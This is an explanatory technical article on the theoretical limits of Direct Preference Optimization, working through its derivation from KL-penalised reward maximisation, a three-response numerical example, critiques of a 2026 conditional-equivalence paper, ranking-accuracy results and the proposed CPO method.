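# Theoretical limits of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)

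## How DPO is derived from reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people or other models have marked the better one. Training shifts the model towards the kind of response they prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. RLHF trains a second network to predict human preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the model's scores from that network. DPO skips both steps. Its loss function takes a few lines of code and requires no sampling from the model during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on a family of small open-weight models, describes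 reasoning models whose final training stage, after reinforcement learning, is an online variant of DPO in which a reward model scores newly generated responses.

Under certain assumptions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is provably the same model that RLHF would reach if its reinforcement learning worked perfectly. Much of the theory on DPO's limits comes from dropping one of these assumptions and working out what the loss then optimises. This section goes through the derivation line by line to show where each assumption enters.

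### Policies, preferences and two-stage RLHF

A language model can be viewed as a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model that training starts from and that we measure change against. It is usually a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (for "win" and "lose").

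Preference labels are noisy. Two people shown the same pair will often disagree. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, gives this noise a definite form. It assigns each response a number, its reward r(x,y), and assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

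Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the log-odds of a preference (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) equal the difference in reward, and the derivation uses this form throughout.

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

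L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

over the dataset. The second stage trains the policy to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over y drawn from π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely produces. The positive number β sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and a policy without the penalty tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Because text consists of discrete tokens, one cannot simply differentiate J, so the usual tool for this stage is a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly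 samples responses and nudges the policy towards those that scored well.

What follows uses an example small enough to compute by hand, with one prompt and three possible responses. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The reference policy therefore produces the best response least often. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.7 with no penalty, so J = 0.70. Always choosing the third response raises the expected reward to 2 but incurs a KL penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so J falls to 0.39.

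### The closed-form optimum

The best policy for J has an explicit formula. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

with the sum over all responses. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. In general it does not, so divide it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), known as the partition function. The result is a proper distribution:

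π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique maximiser. The formula predates DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work on reinforcement learning. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward".

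In the example, the three weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The expected reward is 1.35 and the divergence is 0.32, so J is 1.03, which matches log Z as it should. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.027 here. The second response has a reward of 1, so its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292, even though its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7.

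The last form of J also implies that a policy scoring ε below the maximum has a divergence of exactly ε/β from π*. In the example, where β = 1, the reference policy falls short by 0.33, so its divergence from π* is also 0.33. A policy can therefore score close to the maximum only if it is close to π*, but a smaller β allows a larger divergence for the same shortfall.

The maximisation runs over every distribution on responses, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class", but a network of a given size can represent only some of these distributions. The formula is exact but nearly useless for computation, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. That sum is easy with three responses, but real responses run to hundreds of tokens, each from a vocabulary of many thousands, so there are far too many to sum over.

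### In what sense the problem is "constrained"

Papers on RLHF and DPO often describe the problem as "KL-constrained" reward maximisation, although J contains a penalty rather than a constraint. For each β, however, a policy that maximises J also maximises expected reward subject to some limit on the KL divergence. Suppose π* maximises J and has divergence Δ from the reference policy. Any policy with divergence at most Δ has a penalty no larger than that of π*. If it also had a higher expected reward, it would have a higher J, which is impossible. So π* has the highest expected reward of all policies within divergence Δ.

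Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, go in the other direction. They start from a hard limit, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ, and prove that the solution is unique and has the same tilted form, with the strength of the tilt (which corresponds to 1/β) chosen so that the divergence equals Δ exactly. For the three-response example the correspondence looks like this:

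| β | Optimal policy | Expected reward | Divergence from π_ref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very large | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.32, 0.35) | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| near 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At the bottom of the table, once the KL limit is looser than 1.61, the constraint no longer binds and no positive β corresponds to the limit. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) covers the same boundary case for a different problem, which adds another KL term to the RLHF objective. In that problem, a penalty coefficient of zero suffices once the tolerance is loose enough.

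Fixing β does not set Δ in advance, because the divergence also depends on the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio r/β appears in π*, so doubling every reward while keeping β = 1 moves the example from the third row of the table to the fourth and nearly triples the divergence. Yang and colleagues limit the divergence on each prompt, and the tilt that meets this limit will generally differ between prompts. Using a single β for the whole dataset instead corresponds to a cap on the average divergence, so the policy can move far on prompts where there is much reward to gain and barely move on the others.

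Practitioners of RLHF often care more about the divergence than about β. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes research on how to use a "KL budget", measured from the initial model, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that β often changes during training to hold the divergence near a target. This is possible because RLHF samples from the policy during training and can measure how far it has moved. DPO has no such running measurement, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that it enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. The experiments of Rafailov and colleagues show this difference. They varied the conservatism of PPO by setting target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and that of DPO by setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

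### From the optimum to the DPO loss

So far the reward was known and the policy was the unknown. DPO turns the formula round. Take logarithms of the expression for π* and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This holds for any reward function and its optimal policy. One could compute the reward from the policy, except that the expression still contains Z(x), which is intractable.

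The Bradley-Terry model removes it. Preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

In the example, β log(π*/π_ref) comes to −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 for the three responses. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 1.027, so the differences between them are unchanged. The derivation depends on log Z cancelling when one reward is subtracted from another. This requires both responses to answer the same prompt, because the partition functions of two different prompts would differ, and it requires a preference model that uses only reward differences.

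For a policy π_θ still in training, the same expression defines the implicit reward:

r̂_θ(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Substituting it for the reward model in the first-stage loss of RLHF gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π_θ) = −E[log σ(r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l))]

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref)), where δ_θ and δ_ref are the values of the log-ratio δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) under the trained and reference policies. The log-ratio is positive when a policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The loss falls as δ_θ rises relative to δ_ref, so it can be low even when the trained policy gives the dispreferred response the higher probability, if the reference policy strongly favoured that response.

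Structurally, DPO is reward modelling. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to preference pairs exactly as the first stage of RLHF does, but it expresses the reward in terms of the policy π_θ. Fitting the reward also completes the second stage, policy optimisation, because π_θ is by construction the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. This is why Rafailov et al. subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

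The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(r̂_θ(x,y_l) − r̂_θ(x,y_w)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, which widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses. The gap can widen without the preferred response itself becoming more probable. The factor in front weights each pair by the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit reward. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair has a weight of one half. When the implicit rewards of a pair differ by 2, the weight is 0.12 if the order is right and 0.88 if it is wrong.

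Rafailov and colleagues found that this factor matters in practice. They compared DPO with an unweighted version that raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The unweighted version's summaries of Reddit posts broke down into long runs of the word "when".

### Recovering the optimum from preferences alone

It remains to check that minimising the loss actually leads back to π*. Imagine unlimited data, so that each pair turns up with its labels in their true proportions. The result is the population loss, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out explicitly. Consider a pair in which labellers prefer the first response with probability p, and let h be the gap between the two implicit rewards. That pair contributes

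−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(h))

The derivative with respect to h is σ(h) − p, which is zero when σ(h) = p, that is, when h equals the log-odds of the preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, among all functions of a prompt and two responses, only the true log-odds minimise the population loss. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) expresses the loss, up to a constant, as the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and those of the model, which has a minimum of zero.

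Under the Bradley-Terry model the rewards 0, 1 and 2 make labellers prefer the second response to the first 73.1% of the time, the third to the second 73.1%, and the third to the first 88.1%. Someone who sees only these percentages and π_ref can recover the optimal policy. The first percentage has log-odds of 1, which requires

log(π(y₂)/π(y₁)) − log(0.3/0.5) = 1, hence π(y₂)/π(y₁) = 1.63

The second requires π(y₃)/π(y₂) = 1.81 by the same calculation. Since the three probabilities sum to one, they must be 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to satisfy both ratios, and finding them required neither a reward model nor a partition function.

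The third percentage was not necessary, because the ratio it requires, π(y₃)/π(y₁) = 2.96, is already the product of the other two ratios. The three percentages are consistent because differences between rewards have to add up under the Bradley-Terry assumption. If labellers had preferred the third response to the first only 60% of the time, no policy could satisfy all three equations.

If the three pairs occur equally often, the population loss starts at 0.693 (the value for pure guessing) and reaches its minimum of 0.510 at π*. It cannot reach zero because the labels are noisy. Moving the policy further in the same direction, to (0.02, 0.08, 0.90), raises the loss to 0.680. The policy settles at π* because the gradient contributions from opposing labels cancel there. Of the labels on the first and third responses, 88.1% favour the third, each with a weight of 0.119, and the other 11.9%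 favour the first, each with a weight of 0.881.

The DPO loss contains no KL term, but that balance does what the KL penalty does in RLHF. The policy doesn't put all its probability on the third response because a minority of the labels rank another response above it.

The same policy minimises every pair's contribution to the loss, so how often each pair appears does not affect the resulting policy, provided it appears at all. The pairs therefore need not come from the reference policy, and in principle one can reuse comparisons of text written by another model. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their dialogue experiment, where the model that wrote the responses was unknown, and they built a substitute reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The way pairs are sampled is irrelevant only if some available policy satisfies all the equations at once.

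Dumoulin and colleagues checked the prediction numerically in a toy setting where each "response" is a single number between −10 and 10. A synthetic annotator chose between the two responses in each pair with probability proportional to a known preference distribution p*. This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log p*, so the predicted optimum is proportional to π_ref · (p*)^(1/β). They trained a small network with DPO at β = 1, 4 and 16, and the learned distributions agreed with the formula.

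Evidence from language models is less direct. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they could plot reward against divergence for every run. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one. No policy can beat the optimal trade-off between the true reward and divergence, so PPO must have fallen well short of it. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, but weaker evidence that it found π*. The labels also did not quite fit the theory, because the response with the higher classifier score always won, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model the other response would sometimes win.

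### Reward equivalence classes and Theorem 1

Because π_θ(y|x) must sum to one over all responses, an implicit reward must make π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂_θ(x,y)/β) sum to one as well. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 give a sum of 2.793, so no policy has them as its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues answer the question of whether this constraint rules out some reward functions from the start in the theoretical part of their paper.

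Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x). For example, adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt gives an equivalent function.

- Lemma 1: equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities, under the Bradley-Terry model and under its extension to rankings of several responses, the Plackett-Luce model. The offset f(x) drops out of every difference.
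- Lemma 2: equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. The offset multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z by the same factor.

No number of comparisons can fully determine a reward function (Lemma 1), but the part they leave undetermined has no effect on the policy (Lemma 2).

By Theorem 1, every equivalence class contains a reward function of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π, provided that β is positive and π_ref gives every response a positive probability. The proof takes any reward function in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which is allowed because this term depends only on the prompt. The result is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one function of this form. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, its values are those already computed, (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

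The change of variables therefore loses no generality, because for any pattern of preferences that a reward function can produce, some policy's implicit reward produces the same pattern. The main text qualifies this with "under mild assumptions", which is a fair description of the stated conditions, since a language model's output layer hardly ever gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But "for some policy π" ranges over all possible distributions, so the theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists. It does not show that a given transformer can represent that policy, that a finite dataset singles it out, or that gradient descent finds it.

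The claim that DPO and two-stage RLHF reach the same policy is separate from the claim that this policy is optimal for the labellers' true reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the first claim does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. If some finite reward function fits the preferences best, even if the fit is poor, DPO and RLHF with that reward have the same optimal policy. This is because the first-stage loss of any reward function equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, and every policy is optimal for some reward, so minimising one loss also minimises the other. Only the second claim requires the preferences to follow Bradley-Terry, so an objection to that claim alone applies to RLHF as much as to DPO.

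### What the proof needs

Wills and colleagues separate three sources of error: preferences that no reward function can express, a model with too little capacity, and too little data. The derivation gives a slightly longer list. DPO returns the policy that maximises the labellers' true reward under the KL penalty only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. **Bradley-Terry preferences.** The log-odds of every preference must equal a difference between two rewards. Without this, the equations for different pairs can contradict one another, as in the 60% case above.
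2. **A policy class that contains π\*.** The closed-form optimum comes from a search over all distributions. If the network cannot represent π\*, the minimiser of the DPO loss and the best available policy for J can be different policies.
3. **Enough labels per pair to estimate probabilities.** The argument uses the figure of 73.1%. A single label on a pair shows 0% or 100%, and those correspond to infinite differences in reward. A network can pool evidence across similar pairs, but the proof takes the true percentages as known.
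4. **Comparisons that connect all relevant responses.** Dumoulin and colleagues assume that every pair has some chance of appearing. Under Bradley-Terry a chain is enough: first against second and second against third settles the whole example. If nobody ever compares the third response with anything, the loss fixes the ratio of the other two and leaves the probability of the third completely open.
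5. **An optimiser that finds the minimum.** Everything above describes the lowest point of the loss. With three responses and a free parameter for the log-probability of each, the loss is convex and gradient descent will get there. For the weights of a transformer there is no such guarantee, and practitioners often stop training early on purpose.

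## What the optimal policy inherits from the reference policy

Suppose all five conditions hold, so that DPO returns exactly the policy π* that maximises the labellers' true reward under the KL penalty. That policy can still give a dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. Rearranging the earlier formula for the difference between two rewards shows why:

δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β, where Δr = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

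The optimal policy's log-ratio between two responses is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a term for the difference in reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule in log-odds, with the reference policy as the prior and the preference as evidence that counts for less as β grows.

Suppose a pair has δ(π_ref) = −3, so the reference policy produces the dispreferred response 20 times as often as the preferred one, and Δr = 1, so 73% of labellers choose y_w. With β = 0.5, the optimal log-ratio is −3 + 2 = −1, and the dispreferred response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. With β = 0.1, the log-ratio is −3 + 10 = 7, and the preferred response is about 1,100 times as likely. The preferred response becomes the more likely one when β falls below 1/3. The earlier three-response example shows a milder version of this effect. At β = 2, the optimal policy gives the second response a probability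 of 0.322 and the first 0.325, even though the second has a higher reward.

The labels therefore determine only the change in the log-ratio, Δr/β. Where the policy ends up also depends on where it started.

### The claim that the equivalence is conditional

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Yang and colleagues of the 2024 paper on asymptotics) use this identity to criticize DPO. They argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability for every pair in the data, so δ(π*) > 0. By the identity, this requires δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β for every pair, which is their Proposition 3.2.

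When a pair violates the condition, they say, training can end in an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies with δ(π_ref) < δ(π) < 0. Such a policy improves on the reference policy, and so has a lower DPO loss, but still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair meets the condition. Otherwise, RLHF converges to π*, while DPO maximises "relative advantage" over the reference policy.

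Older methods for learning to rank use a hinge loss, max(0, m − (s_w − s_l)), which reaches zero once the preferred item's score s_w exceeds the other item's score s_l by a target margin m. Yang and colleagues show that the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, δ(π_ref) − δ(π_θ)) as β goes to infinity. The target margin is then δ(π_ref), which is negative whenever the reference policy favours the dispreferred response.

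The picture has the correct sign, but it describes the limit of an infinitely strong KL penalty, where Δr/β vanishes and the best policy is the reference policy. Practical values of β are far from this limit. At β = 0.1, a policy exactly at the target has a loss of 0.693 and must raise its log-ratio by another 10 to reduce the loss to 0.313.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The step in the derivation that replaces the reward with an expression in π* is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether δ(π*) is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix and say the assumption matters only for the equivalence of the two objectives. They argue that the objectives are not equivalent because the DPO loss always falls as δ(π_θ) rises, so δ is infinite at the DPO optimum but may be negative at the RLHF optimum. To prove this, they start from π*, move some probability from y_l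 to y_w on a pair that violates the condition, and show that the loss falls.

The calculation counts only the labels that favour y_w. Under the Bradley-Terry model some labellers choose y_l, and the loss on their labels goes up. For the pair above, with β = 0.5 and 73.1% of labels in favour of y_w, the figures are:

| δ(π_θ) | Loss on labels favouring y_w | Average loss over all labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
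| −3 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −1 (RLHF optimum) | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.665 |

The average loss is lowest at −1, exactly where RLHF has its optimum, even though this pair violates the condition.

The proof also never uses the violation. Moving probability towards y_w lowers the one-sided loss on any pair, including pairs that the reference policy already ranks correctly. If the step were valid, it would refute the equivalence everywhere, including the cases where it holds according to the other half of the theorem. That half matches the policy to the full preference probability, so it allows for labels in both directions. Real datasets often have only one label per pair. The middle column then does describe the loss, and minimizing it pushes δ(π_θ) up without limit, whichever response the reference policy ranks higher.

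So when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class is unrestricted, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum on both sides of the threshold. The condition in Proposition 3.2 determines whether that shared optimum ranks the pair as most labellers do. In the worked example, π* lies in the "undesirable" space, since −1 is between −3 and 0.

Yang and colleagues grant that RLHF produces the same wrong ranking, but they still distinguish it from DPO because RLHF's trade-off is explicit. An engineer can therefore diagnose the problem and adjust β or the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal the problem. This defence is weak because DPO has the same β with the same effect, and its loss already contains both log-probabilities, so logging the sign of δ(π_θ) during training takes almost no extra computation.

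### Does the gradient vanish?

In a separate argument about optimisation, Yang and colleagues claim that when δ(π_ref) is very negative, the gradient starts small and shrinks further during training, which keeps δ(π) below zero.

The first half of this is incorrect. The gradient weight on a pair, σ(−β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref))), starts at one half no matter how badly the reference policy ranks the pair, and it shrinks only as the policy improves. With β = 0.1, when the log-ratio reaches zero, the weight is 0.43 for a pair whose log-ratio started at −3, 0.27 for one that started at −10, and 0.009 for one that started at −47.

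If a pair's log-ratio, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), starts far below zero, the DPO gradient is indeed weak by the time the log-ratio nears zero. But raising the log-ratio from −47 to zero at β = 0.1 requires an implicit reward under which 99% of labellers choose y_w. If the true figure is 73%, the exact optimum leaves the log-ratio at −37, as would RLHF.

### How often reference policies rank pairs wrongly

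Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the preference pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term Δr/β averaged only 0.20.

That average looks too small. It implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model labellers would then agree with the preferred label at most 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The rewards are more likely scores on a reward model's own scale, which need not match log-odds. As a rough correction, if the log-ratios are normally distributed and every pair has Δr = 1, the violation rate falls to about 37%, so violations remain common.

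Much of the spread probably comes from length. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so at an average of −0.5 per token, 100 extra tokens lower it by 50. At β = 0.1, the longer response would need a reward 5 higher to be as likely as the shorter one under the optimal policy, which corresponds to labellers preferring it 99.3% of the time.

Two years earlier, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had studied the same quantity in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and called it ranking accuracy. It is the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. Reward accuracy is instead the share of pairs on which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so it measures improvement over the reference policy. A DPO model can have high reward accuracy while its ranking accuracy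 hardly changes.

They scored 16 open models on six preference datasets. On a validation set from AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair, the results for models after preference training were:

| Model | Ranking accuracy, whole response | Ranking accuracy, averaged per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40% | 53% |

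The developers of the last two models used RLHF, so low ranking accuracy is not peculiar to DPO.

Chen and colleagues compare these figures with an "idealised" ranking accuracy, the score of a policy that optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. Their formula is the δ identity with the exponential taken on both sides:

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

where α is the share of raters who prefer y_w. They derive it for DPO and RLHF together and treat the dependence on the reference policy as a limit on both, which is the correct reading of the identity.

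Since they did not know every model's β, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, on whole responses, the idealised accuracy was between 90% and 100%, with a median of 99%, against a measured 42%. The lower end of this range is hard to reconcile with the formula. The minimum should occur at β = 10, where even a unanimous vote adds only about 0.69 to the log-ratio. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of these pairs correctly, so to reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to lie within 0.69 of a tie, which is implausible for whole responses. The upper end is also doubtful, because four votes give only a crude estimate of α and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement. The measured accuracies are solid, but how far they fall below the ideal is much less certain.

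### Why training rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human judgements about assistant replies, using three random seeds per model. They tracked 1,000 training pairs through each run to see how the ranking changed. The loss fell steadily and the gap between implicit rewards widened, but at the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The reference model had already correctly ranked most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly.

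Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the trained model ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βδ(π_ref)). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.55 when δ(π_ref) = −3, 0.049 when it is −30, and 0.007 when it is −50. The loss starts at 0.693, so it can fall a long way before the model corrects a pair that the reference policy ranks badly.

The paper concludes that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy. However, part of the result is explained by the fact that even perfect optimisation would leave some pairs in the "wrong" order. If 70% of labellers agree on a pair, the log-odds are 0.85, and at β = 0.1 the exact optimum raises the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response by 8.5. Any pair whose log-ratio is below −8.5 under the reference policy should therefore stay in the wrong order. Early stopping accounts for some of the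 rest, since ranking accuracy rose substantially only later in training, when the models were overfitting. All of these training runs also used a single dataset, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

### Is the right ranking the right goal?

Yang and colleagues assume that a well-aligned policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than its dispreferred partner. This standard is questionable for whole responses. A policy could spread half of its probability evenly over a thousand good answers, giving each a probability of 0.0005, and give one bad answer 0.001. It would rank the bad answer above every one of those good answers, yet produce it only about once in a thousand samples.

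Figures from Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the HH-RLHF test set, GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, has a ranking accuracy of 46.0%, and Llama-2-7B-chat has 46.2%. On the test set of Stanford Human Preferences, which draws on Reddit posts, GPT-2 is slightly ahead, at 23.9% against 23.1%. Ranking accuracy cannot separate these two models, so it is a poor measure of the quality of what they write. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it for that purpose, and they note that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability. Averaging per token removes much of this effect, but models do not generate text by sampling from the averaged probabilities.

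The paper also compares ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (here GPT-4) prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Early in DPO training on Pythia 2.8B, both rose. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing.

A second experiment multiplied δ(π_ref) in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. By the earlier derivation, the optimal policy then inherits that multiple of the reference log-ratio. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the factor was at least 1.25, which gives the reference policy more weight than the factor of 1 in ordinary DPO. Improving ranking accuracy by giving the reference policy less weight can therefore make the generated text worse.

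### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose to correct the ranking directly. Their method is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which shares its initials with the older Contrastive Preference Optimization. It adds a term to the RLHF objective:

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[δ(π)]

The last average runs over the labelled pairs, and γ sets its weight. Despite the name this is a bonus for correct ranking, and no constraint forces δ(π) above zero. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so for a single pair the best policy satisfies

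Δr = β(δ(π*) − δ(π_ref)) − γ(1/π*(y_w|x) + 1/π*(y_l|x))

The inverse probabilities belong to the unknown π*, so the authors replace them with those of the reference policy. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the CPO loss:

L_CPO = −E[log σ(β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref)) − m)], where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

With γ = 0, the loss reduces to DPO's. Otherwise, the implicit reward of y_w must exceed that of y_l by m before the loss on the pair drops below 0.693. According to the paper's derivation, the optimum rises to δ(π_ref) + (Δr + m)/β, and a large enough γ makes the optimum positive for every pair.

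The problem is that m is too large. A response of 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has a probability of e^(−150), and the inverse is about 10^65. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic overflows above about 10^38. Even with exact arithmetic, a margin this large would give every pair a gradient weight of one, which would turn CPO into the unweighted update that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat the word "when". The published algorithm still uses the raw inverse probabilities, without correcting for length.

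The theory behind replacing π* with π_ref does not cover this case either. Its error bound requires γ to be at most β/(2e) times the smallest reference probability in the dataset. At β = 0.1, this limit is below 0.02 even if that probability is 1, but the experiments use γ = 0.25.

The experiments probably used a much smaller margin, because the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.46% to 33.97% when γ increased from 0.10 to 0.25. If m were extremely large, all gradient weights would equal one at both settings and γ would make no difference. Per-token probabilities around one half would give m = 1 at γ = 0.25, and the paper also describes a version with a constant margin. But with m = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum rises by only 10, which is too little to guarantee a positive log-ratio on every pair when the standard deviation is 47, so a margin small enough to train with loses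 the theoretical guarantee.

A second method, E-CPOC, avoids inverse probabilities. It starts from a true constraint, δ(π) ≥ γ on every pair, and computes its margin from δ(π_ref) alone. The paper describes it as provably equivalent to RLHF with that constraint, but proves only that the log-ratio under E-CPOC is at least as high as under constrained RLHF. In the worked example with β = 0.5 and a required log-ratio of 1, constrained RLHF stops at 1, while E-CPOC reaches 3 in the limit where its smoothing disappears. The paper reports no experiments with E-CPOC.

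### What the CPO experiments show

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CPO and compared it with other methods on two benchmarks that use a language model to judge open-ended answers. SimPO, the closest competitor, does not use a reference policy and scores responses by their average log-probability per token.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
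| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 (17.8–20.7) |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

The gain over DPO on Arena-Hard is fairly clear. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain is 1.5 points with length correction and about half a point without it, and neither figure has a confidence interval. The table includes no RLHF run, so it can't be used to test the claim that DPO and RLHF differ when the condition fails.

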